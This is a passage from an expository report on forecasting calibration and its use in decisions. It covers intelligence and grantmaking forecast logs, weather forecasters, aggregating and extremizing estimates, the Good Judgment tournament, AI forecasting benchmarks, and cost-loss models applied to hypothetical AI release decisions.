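| Original forecast | 0% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
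|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected forecast | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

This cut the typical gap between forecast probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. It would lower the Brier score by nearly a fifth, from 0.074 to about 0.060.

However, the rounding turns "almost certain" into "certain", which is a serious drawback because a minister told that something is certain has no reason to plan for the alternative. Without rounding, the formula turns 90% into about 99%, which is safer. The gain would also probably be smaller on new forecasts than on the 1,514 that Mandel and Barnes used to choose the value of 2.2.

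They advise other intelligence organizations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They also point out that regular readers may already have learned to treat the analysts' forecasts as too timid. Those readers would correct the forecasts a second time unless they knew about the change.

### Predictions about grants

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the foundation first experimented with logging predictions in early 2016. It wanted to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its decisions and check them later. It also commissioned a calibration game to train its staff. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 of those true or false.

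The results were nearly the reverse of the Canadian ones. The calibration error for Open Philanthropy in this table is what Prieto's other figures imply:

| | Canadian intelligence | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | 1,514 | 743 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| Resolution | 0.182 | 0.037 |
| Calibration error | 0.016 | about 0.004 |
| Brier score (0 to 1) | 0.074 | 0.217 |

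Open Philanthropy's staff were better calibrated than the Canadian analysts, but their forecasts were much less informative. Their Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.250 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Perfect calibration would have lowered it only to about 0.213, so further calibration training could have improved it very little. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but resolution takes research. Staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, and the foundation wasn't sure that spending longer on them would be worth the time.

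Training may have contributed to the good calibration, but Prieto's figures can't show this because they include no comparison with untrained staff or with the same people before training. They also don't show that scores changed later grants. When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grantmaking, the reply was that decision-makers probably treated them as one piece of evidence among others. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for outside forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants.

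GiveWell has better evidence that checking predictions can affect decisions. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 of which had results. Calibration was reasonable, with some overconfidence. Staff learned more from the forecasts they couldn't score. For example, they gave a 60% chance that a programme's updated cost-effectiveness estimate would reach a certain level by April 2023, but nobody had updated the estimate by then. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, and began to plan training and yearly reviews.

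GiveWell then began longer reviews of individual grants, which it calls lookbacks. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* compares the number of deaths GiveWell expected two programmes to prevent with its later estimates. For a vaccination programme in Nigeria, the estimate rose from 4,300 to 7,900, mainly because the cost per child had halved. For a vitamin A programme, it fell from 2,200 to 450, because fewer children were deficient than GiveWell had thought and more would have received the supplements anyway. As a result, GiveWell says it has become more cautious about acting on uncertain local data and talks to more local officials before making grants.

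This is GiveWell's own account, and the later figures are also estimates. GiveWell corrected its first published version after finding an error that had roughly halved the estimated benefit of the vaccination programme. Still, these changes came from working out why particular estimates had been wrong, which a calibration chart doesn't show. Such reviews take a lot of staff time, although GiveWell said in 2026 that AI had made some of the analysis more feasible, including work on interview transcripts.

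### What weather forecasters have that others lack

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns the result within about a day, then makes another forecast of the same kind. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American results that forecasters in these conditions can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Practice alone may not explain this, because Murphy and Daan found in field studies in the 1980s that explicit feedback on calibration also helped weather forecasters.

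However, feedback doesn't fully explain forecasters' calibration. They also know how often it usually rains at a given time of year, and by the early 1970s the US weather service was already sending them statistical forecasts as guidance. Feedback also didn't stop them from worrying about how the public would interpret their figures. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 forecasters and found that this concern affected about half of them. Some moved their forecasts closer to a plain yes or no, and others closer to the usual frequency of rain.

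Feedback on most institutional forecasts is slower and messier. About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions were about outcomes more than two years away, and by then a grantmaker may have forgotten the reasoning behind a prediction or changed jobs.

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast at work can also change the event it predicts. If an analyst says there is an 80% chance that outsiders will defeat a model's safeguards, the company may strengthen them before release. If nobody then gets through, the forecast will score badly, although it may have been right and very useful. The analyst could instead forecast what would happen if the company released the model unchanged, but nobody could score that forecast unless the company did so. About 15% of the Canadian judgments were conditional in this way, and Mandel and Barnes left them out. A log may therefore miss some of the forecasts that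 most influenced decisions.

### How many forecasts a log needs

Suppose an organization wants to know whether the things its staff call 90% likely really happen only 80% of the time. Some misses will happen by chance, so it needs enough forecasts to tell bad luck from overconfidence. Statisticians usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. The number of forecasts needed is then:

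n = [(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 86

The two square roots measure how much single outcomes vary if the true frequency is 90% or 80%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The difference between the two frequencies is squared in the denominator, so smaller errors take far more data to detect:

| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts needed |
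|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 |
| 60% | 50% | 191 |

These counts are for forecasts at one level of confidence, not the whole log. The Canadian analysts averaged about 100 scored forecasts each, spread over nine levels. An analyst who made a fifth of her forecasts at 90% would have about 20 at that level, too few to detect a ten-point error reliably. An AI company that released a model every month and made one 90% forecast about each would need more than seven years to reach 86 forecasts.

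Open Philanthropy's log had only eight forecasts above 90%. Prieto reports that slightly more than half came true, which must mean five. The method he uses for his charts gives a plausible range of about 35% to 83% for the true frequency. That is good reason to suspect overconfidence, but the range is too wide to show how far the staff should lower their figures.

The calculation also assumes that the forecasts are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same election or the same model, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, then 86 forecasts provide only as much information as 39 independent ones. The organization would need about 190 to get as much information as 86 independent forecasts provide.

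An organization can find out sooner whether its people are well calibrated by combining their forecasts, or by testing for overconfidence at all levels of probability at once. Mandel and Barnes could precisely measure the Canadian division's underconfidence because they had all 1,514 forecasts. But Prieto found that calibration varied a lot between grantmakers, so some would do worse if they followed advice based on the group's average.

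### What people do when they know they will be scored

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores without getting better at forecasting. If an analyst averages a Brier score of 0.20 on 50 hard questions and then adds 50 near-certainties at 99%, all of which come true, her average falls to 0.10. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because people tend to write down predictions they feel able to make. At Open Philanthropy, long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones, and Prieto suspects this may be because staff avoided the long-range questions that looked hardest.

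A colleague could write the questions instead. Open Philanthropy tried this but expected it to be hard to scale, because the colleague needs a lot of background and much of the information is confidential. An organization could also compare people only on questions they have all answered, which is easier on platforms that pool many employees' forecasts. GiveWell has posted some of its questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus so outsiders can forecast them too.

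Analysts can also avoid a bad score by writing vaguely, for example that something "could" happen, if their organization leaves vague forecasts out of the scoring. In the follow-up study of Canadian forecasts, 1,609 of the 3,622 were too imprecise to score. An organization can remove this advantage by treating every vague forecast as 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did in their check.

Analysts can also hedge with numbers, by moving their probabilities towards 50%. The Brier score discourages this, but an analyst may care more about how her manager will react to a confident mistake. The Canadian analysts' greater caution on important questions fits that explanation. If nobody was showing them their scores, the scores weren't the reason for their caution.

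How managers treat single misses therefore matters. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 20 independent forecasts at 90% has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong. If her manager demands an explanation each time, she will learn to say 70%. In a presentation on an early stage of the Canadian research, Defence R&D Canada noted that assessments of intelligence are often autopsies of failures or near misses. Reviewing every forecast, including the successes, is fairer to the analyst and lets her manager compare her misses with the two that 20 such forecasts should produce on average.

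## How individual estimates become the institution's estimate

An organization that has trained its analysts and scored their forecasts still has to combine their estimates into one. It can average them or hold a meeting to settle on a number. Averaging makes calibrated forecasts too cautious, and a meeting can make people more confident without giving them new evidence.

### Two calibrated analysts and their average

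Suppose outsiders have defeated the safeguards on half of an AI company's past models within a month of release, so the odds of a break-in on the next model are one to one before testing. Two analysts then run separate tests. Each test is right 80% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. An analyst whose test predicts a break-in gives it a probability of 80%, and one whose test predicts no break-in gives it 20%. Both analysts are perfectly calibrated.

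When both estimates are 80%, their average is also 80%, but a break-in follows 94% of the time. Suppose 100 of 200 releases end in a break-in. Both tests give a warning in 64 of those 100 (80% of 80%) and in 4 of the 100 releases where the safeguards hold (20% of 20%), so 64 of the 68 releases with two warnings end in a break-in.

| What the analysts say | Average | Releases | Break-ins | Share with a break-in |
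|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 80% | 68 | 64 | 94% |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 50% | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| Both say 20% | 20% | 68 | 4 | 6% |

The average is still more accurate than either analyst alone. Each analyst has a Brier score of 0.160 on the scale from 0 to 1, while the average scores 0.131. The company would score 0.118 if it said 94% or 6% whenever the two analysts agreed.

Any group of calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree has the same problem. When a calibrated forecaster raises her figure by ten points, the event becomes ten points more frequent. The average of several forecasters moves less than their separate figures do, because one person's high figure often meets another's low one, but it keeps their full connection with what happens. The frequency of the event therefore rises faster than the average does. The ratio between the two is:

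slope = mean variance of the individual forecasts / variance of their average

A calibrated forecast has a slope of 1, and the average has a slope above 1 unless the forecasters always agree. In the example, the average's slope is 0.09 / 0.0612, or about 1.47, so an average that is 30 points above 50% should be 44 points above it.

Training can therefore improve each analyst's estimates while making their average worse. Suppose that before their course both analysts overreacted to their tests and said 94% or 6%. Each was overconfident, because the break-ins she gave 94% happened only 80% of the time. But when both said 94%, a break-in did happen 94% of the time, so their average was right. After the course they say 80% or 20%. Each analyst's own score improves from 0.180 to 0.160, but the score of their average worsens from 0.118 to 0.131. Real overconfidence will rarely offset the underconfidence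 that averaging causes so exactly. Still, an organization that trains its analysts and keeps averaging their estimates as before may improve less than the analysts do, and could even get worse.

### Extremizing and its dangers

The remedy is to push the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A common formula is the one Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts, and it is simplest when written in odds:

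corrected odds = (odds of the average)ᵃ

In the example, a should be 2. An average of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 94%. Mandel and Barnes were correcting the estimates of analysts who were individually too cautious. Here only the analysts' average needs correcting.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project used this approach to win the first two years of the US intelligence forecasting tournament. The project's best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters and to recent forecasts, then moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

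However, the formula treats agreement as extra evidence even when forecasters rely on the same source. If both analysts had relied on the same test, their agreement would add nothing, and 80% would still be right. Moving to 94% would worsen the score from 0.160 to 0.180. The error grows with the size of the group. If ten colleagues all say 80% and the company treats their evidence as independent, the odds come to 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one, even though all ten may have relied on a single report. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, mention a method that accounts for how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Colleagues who attend the same briefings will need a value of *a* much closer to 1 than strangers would. The company has to estimate *a* from past forecasts, and few companies have enough of them.

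Rare events cause a different problem, because the formula assumes that 50% is the neutral starting point. Suppose only 10% of releases end in a break-in, and each analyst's separate test raises her estimate to 30%. Two independent warnings together justify about 62%. With a set at 2, the formula instead lowers the average to 16%, because 30% is below 50%. The company should measure how far each analyst has moved from the base rate and multiply the movements:

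combined odds = base-rate odds × (odds₁ / base-rate odds) × (odds₂ / base-rate odds)

The base-rate odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11, and each analyst has multiplied them by 3.86. The combined odds are 0.11 × 3.86 × 3.86, or about 1.65 to 1. The worst failures are usually rare, so a company that extremized mechanically could dismiss the warnings that matter most.

Extremizing also worsens the score when something unlikely happens. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained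 people working alone. A steady forecast of 15% would have scored about the same as the trained teams. Extremizing with a = 2 would have turned that 15% into 3%, for a score of 1.88. One question is little evidence about a method that has to be judged over hundreds, but an institution may face only one such question in a year.

### Training, teams and selection compared

Organizations can also improve the estimates before combining them. Mellers and colleagues tested three ways to do this. They randomly assigned people to training or no training, and to working alone or in online teams of up to 25 members (15 in the second year). For the second year, they also selected the 60 best forecasters (roughly the top 2%) as the first superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

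The table gives the second year's average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scores are for individuals' own forecasts, not pooled team forecasts.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
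| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks, training alone improved scores by about 8%, teamwork by 18%, and the two together by 28%. The superforecasters' scores, where lower is better, were about half those of untrained people working alone. In the first and last weeks, trained teams did no better than untrained ones. The comparison is slightly biased against training, because some people in the second year's untrained group had taken a different course the year before. Even so, an organization that can afford only one of training, teams or selection would do better to choose teams or selection.

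The team effect also includes some effect of instruction, since the project taught team members to criticise each other's forecasts constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence. Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate. The correlation is modest (about 0.2), and keener members may have both commented more and put more work into their forecasts.

The superforecasters' success is harder to explain. The project chose them for their track record and teamed them with each other, and they also worked much harder than other forecasters, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. All 60 joined elite teams, so there was no comparison group of equally good forecasters in ordinary teams. Mellers and colleagues can rule out luck as the main explanation, because lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in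 the second year, and the superforecasters did not. Their advantage came largely from better resolution, which short calibration courses have done little to improve.

An organization that logs predictions could also select its best forecasters, though with more difficulty. The tournament scored 85 questions in its first year and could pick the top 2% from more than two thousand people, but a policy team of twelve is too small to select from in that way.

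### What teamwork did to overconfidence

Moore and colleagues followed the project for a third year and examined nearly half a million forecasts by 2,860 people. They compared people's stated confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome occurred.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
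| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training and teamwork together reduced overconfidence from 4.3 points to 0.7. Training lowered people's confidence by about 1.5 points and raised their accuracy by less than one point. Teamwork raised accuracy by more than two points and made people slightly more confident. Team members had learned from each other, while trained people had mostly become more cautious, as Friedman's officials did after their two-minute warning.

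The effect of teamwork on overconfidence is less certain than the effect of training. Both trained groups were clearly less overconfident than untrained people working alone, but the difference between untrained people in teams and untrained people alone could be due to chance. All these differences were small because even the untrained people working alone were only slightly overconfident.

### When discussion helps

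In the studies that Moore and colleagues review, discussion often raises a group's confidence, especially if the most confident members have the most influence, and it can make people's attitudes more extreme. Groups that suppress dissent reinforce the biases their members share. Mellers and colleagues add that groups tend to neglect information that only one member has, even though that information could make the discussion worthwhile.

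A group is sometimes right to become more extreme. If the two analysts with separate tests compare notes, both should move from 80% to 94%. If they discover that they relied on the same test, both should stay at 80%. Averaging their original estimates gives 80% in either case, but the analysts can find out which case applies by discussing their reasons for ten minutes. Discussion does harm when people become more confident because a colleague agrees, without asking what the colleague's view is based on.

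Suppose eight people estimate a probability of 80% and a ninth estimates 20%. If the ninth has seen a test result that the others haven't, the group should move a long way towards her estimate. But a group that only compares numbers will probably treat her as an outlier.

The tournament's teams were unusual in ways that may have protected them. Their members were strangers who met only on a website, and accuracy was their only task. They had no need to get along or impress each other, and they never had to agree on a number. In the third year, the organizers stopped ranking people within their teams and ranked the teams against each other, because they worried that internal rankings made teammates compete. Moore and colleagues think this setting explains why discussion helped, but they didn't vary its features one at a time, so nobody knows which mattered.

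A release meeting at an AI company has almost none of these features. The participants know each other, some of them decide the others' promotions, and the meeting has to end with one position. The company could still collect a private estimate from everyone beforehand, spend the meeting discussing the reasons for them, and collect private estimates again afterwards. Without the first set of estimates, it could not tell whether eight people had each reached 80% independently or had followed the first person to speak.

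Showing people each other's estimates helps less than putting them in teams. In the tournament's first year, one group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who worked alone without seeing it, but less accurate than people in teams. Among people without training, the scores in the middle weeks were 0.40 for those who worked alone, 0.39 for those who also saw the distribution, and 0.33 for those in teams (lower scores are better).

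People in a meeting also shouldn't defer to whoever claims to know the most. Forecasters in the tournament rated their own expertise on each question, and the ratings had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. The forecasters were well-educated members of the public, so the result may not hold when one person in the meeting built the system under discussion. But if an organization has scored past forecasts, those scores are a better reason to give someone's estimate extra weight.

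### What trained people add when AI systems forecast

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions, and much more cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An organization that wants a calibrated probability on a public question may no longer need to train anyone to produce it.

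The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It gives AI systems questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

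AI appears to have caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with automated news searches. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute cautioned that the overall results fit parity better than an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much.

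Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection has merit. In the tournament, teamwork improved scores more than training did, and frequent updating was one of the things that distinguished superforecasters from other participants. A benchmark that leaves out both probably understates how well such a group can forecast. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

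Each season, the forecasting site Metaculus collects new human forecasts on yes/no questions and compares the median of ten professional forecasters with the median of ten leading bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. In spring 2026, Metaculus put their lead at 1.25 points over 99 questions, which could easily be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points by the summer, which left the two sides practically level. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

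AI forecasts also need to be pooled carefully. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, but all 274 bots together trailed by 12.08. In the spring, the best bot alone was 4.51 points behind, groups of two to ten were about 2 points behind, and larger groups did worse. A company that takes the median answer from many AI systems would do better to find out first which ones forecast well. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots already pool several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap extreme probabilities, which automates part of what calibration training teaches.

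Shared evidence is a more serious problem. On ForecastBench's market questions, both people and AI systems could see a recent market price for the event. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates how much their forecasts improved on that price. On the benchmark's index, which runs up to 100, always forecasting 50% scores 50. In August 2026, repeating the displayed price would have scored 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The institute's own baseline models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so copying the price unchanged would have scored higher.

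Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. If a company averages a market price with three AI forecasts that mostly follow that price, it effectively has one opinion, not four. If it then extremizes the average because the forecasts agree, it treats shared information as independent, as in the example of the ten colleagues who had read one report. Dominus warns that a forecast can resemble the market without having copied it, but the danger for the company is the same either way.

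Markets are a good source of evidence in most fields, but not all. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often the predicted events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

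Skilled groups of people may still improve on a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's forecasts for 16 races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket the day before the election. The company's average Brier score was about 15% better, with one race still undecided. This is weaker evidence than 16 independent races would provide, because much of the advantage came from giving Democratic candidates higher chances in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where they all won. A small national swing toward Republicans could have made all three forecasts look worse.

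People are most likely to improve the institution's estimate when they have evidence that neither the market nor the AI system has. An analyst who has read the same news as a good bot will rarely improve on its forecast, but one who has watched outside testers attack an unreleased model knows something that isn't in any database. She could add her own estimate to the pool or give her notes to the AI system so it can revise its forecast. The company benefits from what she saw either way, but her calibration matters mainly if she gives the number herself.

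Calibration training may have a new use in helping people decide when to defer to AI. Staff who overrate their own judgment could ignore a good AI forecast, much as Sieck and Arkes's participants neglected a good equation until intensive feedback made them less confident. But the equation was much simpler than a modern AI system, and people might need different training to recognise a forecast that is fluent but wrong.

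The AI results also come mostly from questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Alexander lists conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens, among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. A company deciding on a release faces such questions when it asks how likely a break-in would be if it kept or dropped a safeguard. Evidence on how well people answer conditional questions is also limited. About a fifth of the tournament questions that Moore and colleagues studied were conditional, and the project could score only the forecasts whose condition came true.

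## When a better probability changes the decision

A company that improves its estimate of a risk benefits only if the new estimate changes what it does. Weather forecasters use a simple model to work out when that happens, for example when a gardener is deciding whether to protect her roses from frost. In this model, a small improvement in calibration can be worth a lot more than a large one, which can be worth nothing.

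### The cost-loss model

A decision-maker can take a precaution that costs C. If she doesn't take it and the bad event happens, she loses L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when:

p > C / L

The ratio C / L is her decision threshold, the probability at which the better choice changes.

Suppose an AI company would lose 20 units of value by delaying a new model for safety work that would remove any danger, and 100 by releasing a model that turned out to be dangerous. Delaying is then the better choice if the chance of danger is above 20%. An adviser puts that chance at 10%, so the company releases the model. But her record resembles that of the security officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, who gave some statements a 10% chance of being true when 32% of them were. That survey wasn't about AI models,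 so its figure is only an illustration here. If 32% of the models she rates at 10% are dangerous, the company loses 32 units on average by releasing one, compared with 20 by delaying it.

The table shows what the company would do if the adviser gave these models a different probability. In every row, 32% of the models are dangerous.

| Adviser's estimate | Brier score (0 to 1) | Decision | Average cost |
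|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.266 | Release | 32 |
| 15% | 0.247 | Release | 32 |
| 25% | 0.223 | Delay | 20 |
| 32% | 0.218 | Delay | 20 |
| 60% | 0.296 | Delay | 20 |

If training moves the adviser from 10% to 15%, her score improves, but the company still releases the model and so gains nothing from the training. If training moves her to 25%, the company delays and saves 12 per case. Moving her further, to 32%, saves nothing more. An adviser who says 60% has the worst score in the table but still leads the company to the right decision.

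A very short course might shift the adviser's estimate to about 15%. Friedman's two-minute warning moved officials' answers an average of five points closer to 50%. People with extreme estimates may have moved further, but even a proportional shift would take the adviser only to about 17%. Using a log of past forecasts to correct her estimates would bring the full saving.

The Brier score is a better guide to the value of a forecast when many people with different thresholds use it. Suppose they all stand to lose 100, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The adviser's error misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between her estimate and the true frequency. Averaged over everyone, it costs:

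100 × (0.32 − 0.10)² / 2 = 2.42

At 15%, the cost falls to about 1.45. Almost any improvement in a weather service's calibration should therefore help some of its thousands of users. A company deciding on one release has a single threshold, so in this example it saves either 12 or nothing.

### What calibration alone cannot save

Suppose the adviser gives 100 models a 10% chance of being dangerous, and 32 of them are. Correcting her calibration tells the company to delay all 100, including the 68 that are safe. It would do better with a test that could tell some of the dangerous models from the safe ones:

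| What the company does | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Releases all 100 | 3,200 |
| Delays all 100 | 2,000 |
| Delays those that fail a test that is right 80% of the time | 1,424 |
| Delays only the 32 dangerous ones | 640 |

ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, measures the value of forecasts on a scale where acting on the base rate scores 0 and acting on perfect forecasts scores 1. For these 100 models, the adviser scores −0.88 before training, so the company would do better to use the base rate than to follow her advice. Perfect calibration raises her score only to 0, because she still gives every model the same probability. The test scores 0.42. Calibration training can therefore prevent an expensive mistake, but further savings require better resolution.

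### When the model gives no clear answer

Most corrections don't move an estimate across a decision threshold. If the adviser said 90% when the officials' record supports 57%, correcting her estimate wouldn't change the decision, because the company should delay at either figure. A correction can also move an estimate across the threshold when it shouldn't. If a colleague's estimate of 15% was accurate and a course moved her to 25%, the company would lose 20 by delaying, when it would have lost 15 on average by releasing the model.

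The company also has to be free to delay. Having more options can make calibration less important. Suppose a limited release costs 5 and reduces the loss from a dangerous model to 40. It is the best choice for any probability of danger between about 8% and 37.5%, so the company would choose it whether the adviser said 10% or 32%. The average cost would be 17.8, less than the cost of delay. With these figures, the company would gain more by adding this option than by retraining the adviser.

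Someone also has to decide how bad the loss would be, or at least what level of risk is too high, so two executives can agree on the probability and still disagree about the release. If the executives put the loss from a dangerous release at 50 instead of 100, their threshold is 40% and they should release the model even if the chance of danger is 32%. The threshold is also 40% if the loss is 100 but a delay would only halve the chance of danger.

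Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, suggests that officials state their goals as checkable outcomes, rank them by priority, and then ask for a forecast under each option. If officials were deciding whether to send weapons to Ukraine, for example, forecasters would estimate the chances of a Russian retreat and of nuclear escalation with and without the weapons. Officials could then use these probabilities to compare the options, though Spokojny notes that nobody has rigorously studied how well such conditional forecasts work.

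When the possible loss is very large, the threshold is so low that calibration is hard to check there. If a dangerous release would mean a loss of 10,000 and a delay still means a loss of 20, the threshold is 0.2%. If the adviser's 0.2% forecasts are accurate, only about one in 500 of those models should be dangerous, so the company would need thousands of such forecasts to learn whether the adviser was right.

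Averages can also mislead when one loss would be ruinous. Students on the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course learn that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below the cost-loss ratio even though the catastrophe would ruin the client. A company that takes a 1% chance of ruin 100 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, even if each gamble looked good on average.

### Whether training changes choices

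Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training affected a business decision when students didn't know the two were connected. The training covered confirmation bias and two other biases, not calibration. Students at the business school HEC Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes on a video game in which they played amateur detectives looking for a missing neighbour. After each level, they learned how biased their choices had been and did practice problems with feedback.

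In an ordinary class, each student also had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw. The case mirrors the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Racing looked attractive unless the engine was likely to fail. A graph of past failures at different temperatures seemed inconclusive. Students had to compare it with a second graph, which showed the races without failures on a different scale, to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold.

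Most of the 182 students who had trained (58.8%) still made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not yet trained. The article as first printed reports this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches the two percentages.

Students chose their own training sessions, so better decision-makers might have signed up for earlier ones. However, the effect remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades and reasoning scores. It was also at least as large among the 94 students whose sessions were within three days of the class, before or after (48.0% against 72.7%). These students probably differed less from each other, so self-selection is a less likely explanation.

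A more serious limitation is that the right answer was also the cautious one, so training could have produced the same result just by making students more timid. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although adjusting for confidence did not remove the effect. They also gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. Testing students on a second case, in which the team should have raced, would help show whether they had become better at weighing evidence or just more reluctant to take risks.

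The study also provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks before the class, 63.2% chose to race. That is between the rates for untrained and recently trained students, and the group is too small to show which of the two it resembles more.

Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti (2024) acknowledge in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* that most evidence since 1972 has supported the view that people cannot improve their decision-making. Some laboratory experiments with calibration feedback are more encouraging, such as Sieck and Arkes's and the 2026 experiment on memory and reminders.

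However, none of these experiments followed people from a calibration course to the decisions they made at work. In 2022, Spokojny thought there was too little research or experience to know whether forecasting could be built into policy decisions.

### Overconfident executives and their companies

Research on finance chiefs covers real corporate decisions but does not test training. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports a quarterly survey, run from 2001 to 2011, of senior finance executives in the United States, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs). The executives gave ranges meant to have an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while past returns would have justified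 one of about 42 points.

Executives who gave narrow ranges when forecasting the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects, so their overconfidence extended to the forecasts that matter for investment.

Companies with more overconfident CFOs also invested and borrowed somewhat differently. When a CFO's ranges for ten-year market returns were one standard deviation narrower than average, the company's annual investment was higher by about 0.6% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7% of assets. Companies whose CFOs gave narrow one-year ranges had slightly more debt. But one-year ranges had no significant link with investment, and ten-year ranges had none with debt, which makes the pattern less convincing.

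The cause may also run the other way, since a company that plans to expand may hire a bolder CFO. Ben-David and colleagues found that investment tended to rise after a CFO with narrow ten-year ranges arrived, but they say their data can't show that miscalibration caused the rise. They also did not establish that the extra investment was a mistake. If a company was investing too little, a course that made its CFO more cautious could make its decisions worse.

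Some companies may not respond to better forecasts. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, reports survey evidence that companies rely on miscalibrated internal forecasts and on simple decision rules that are slow to change. If a company keeps an old threshold for acting after its costs and possible losses have changed, even a perfect probability can lead it to the wrong choice.

### How rounding and wording affect the decision

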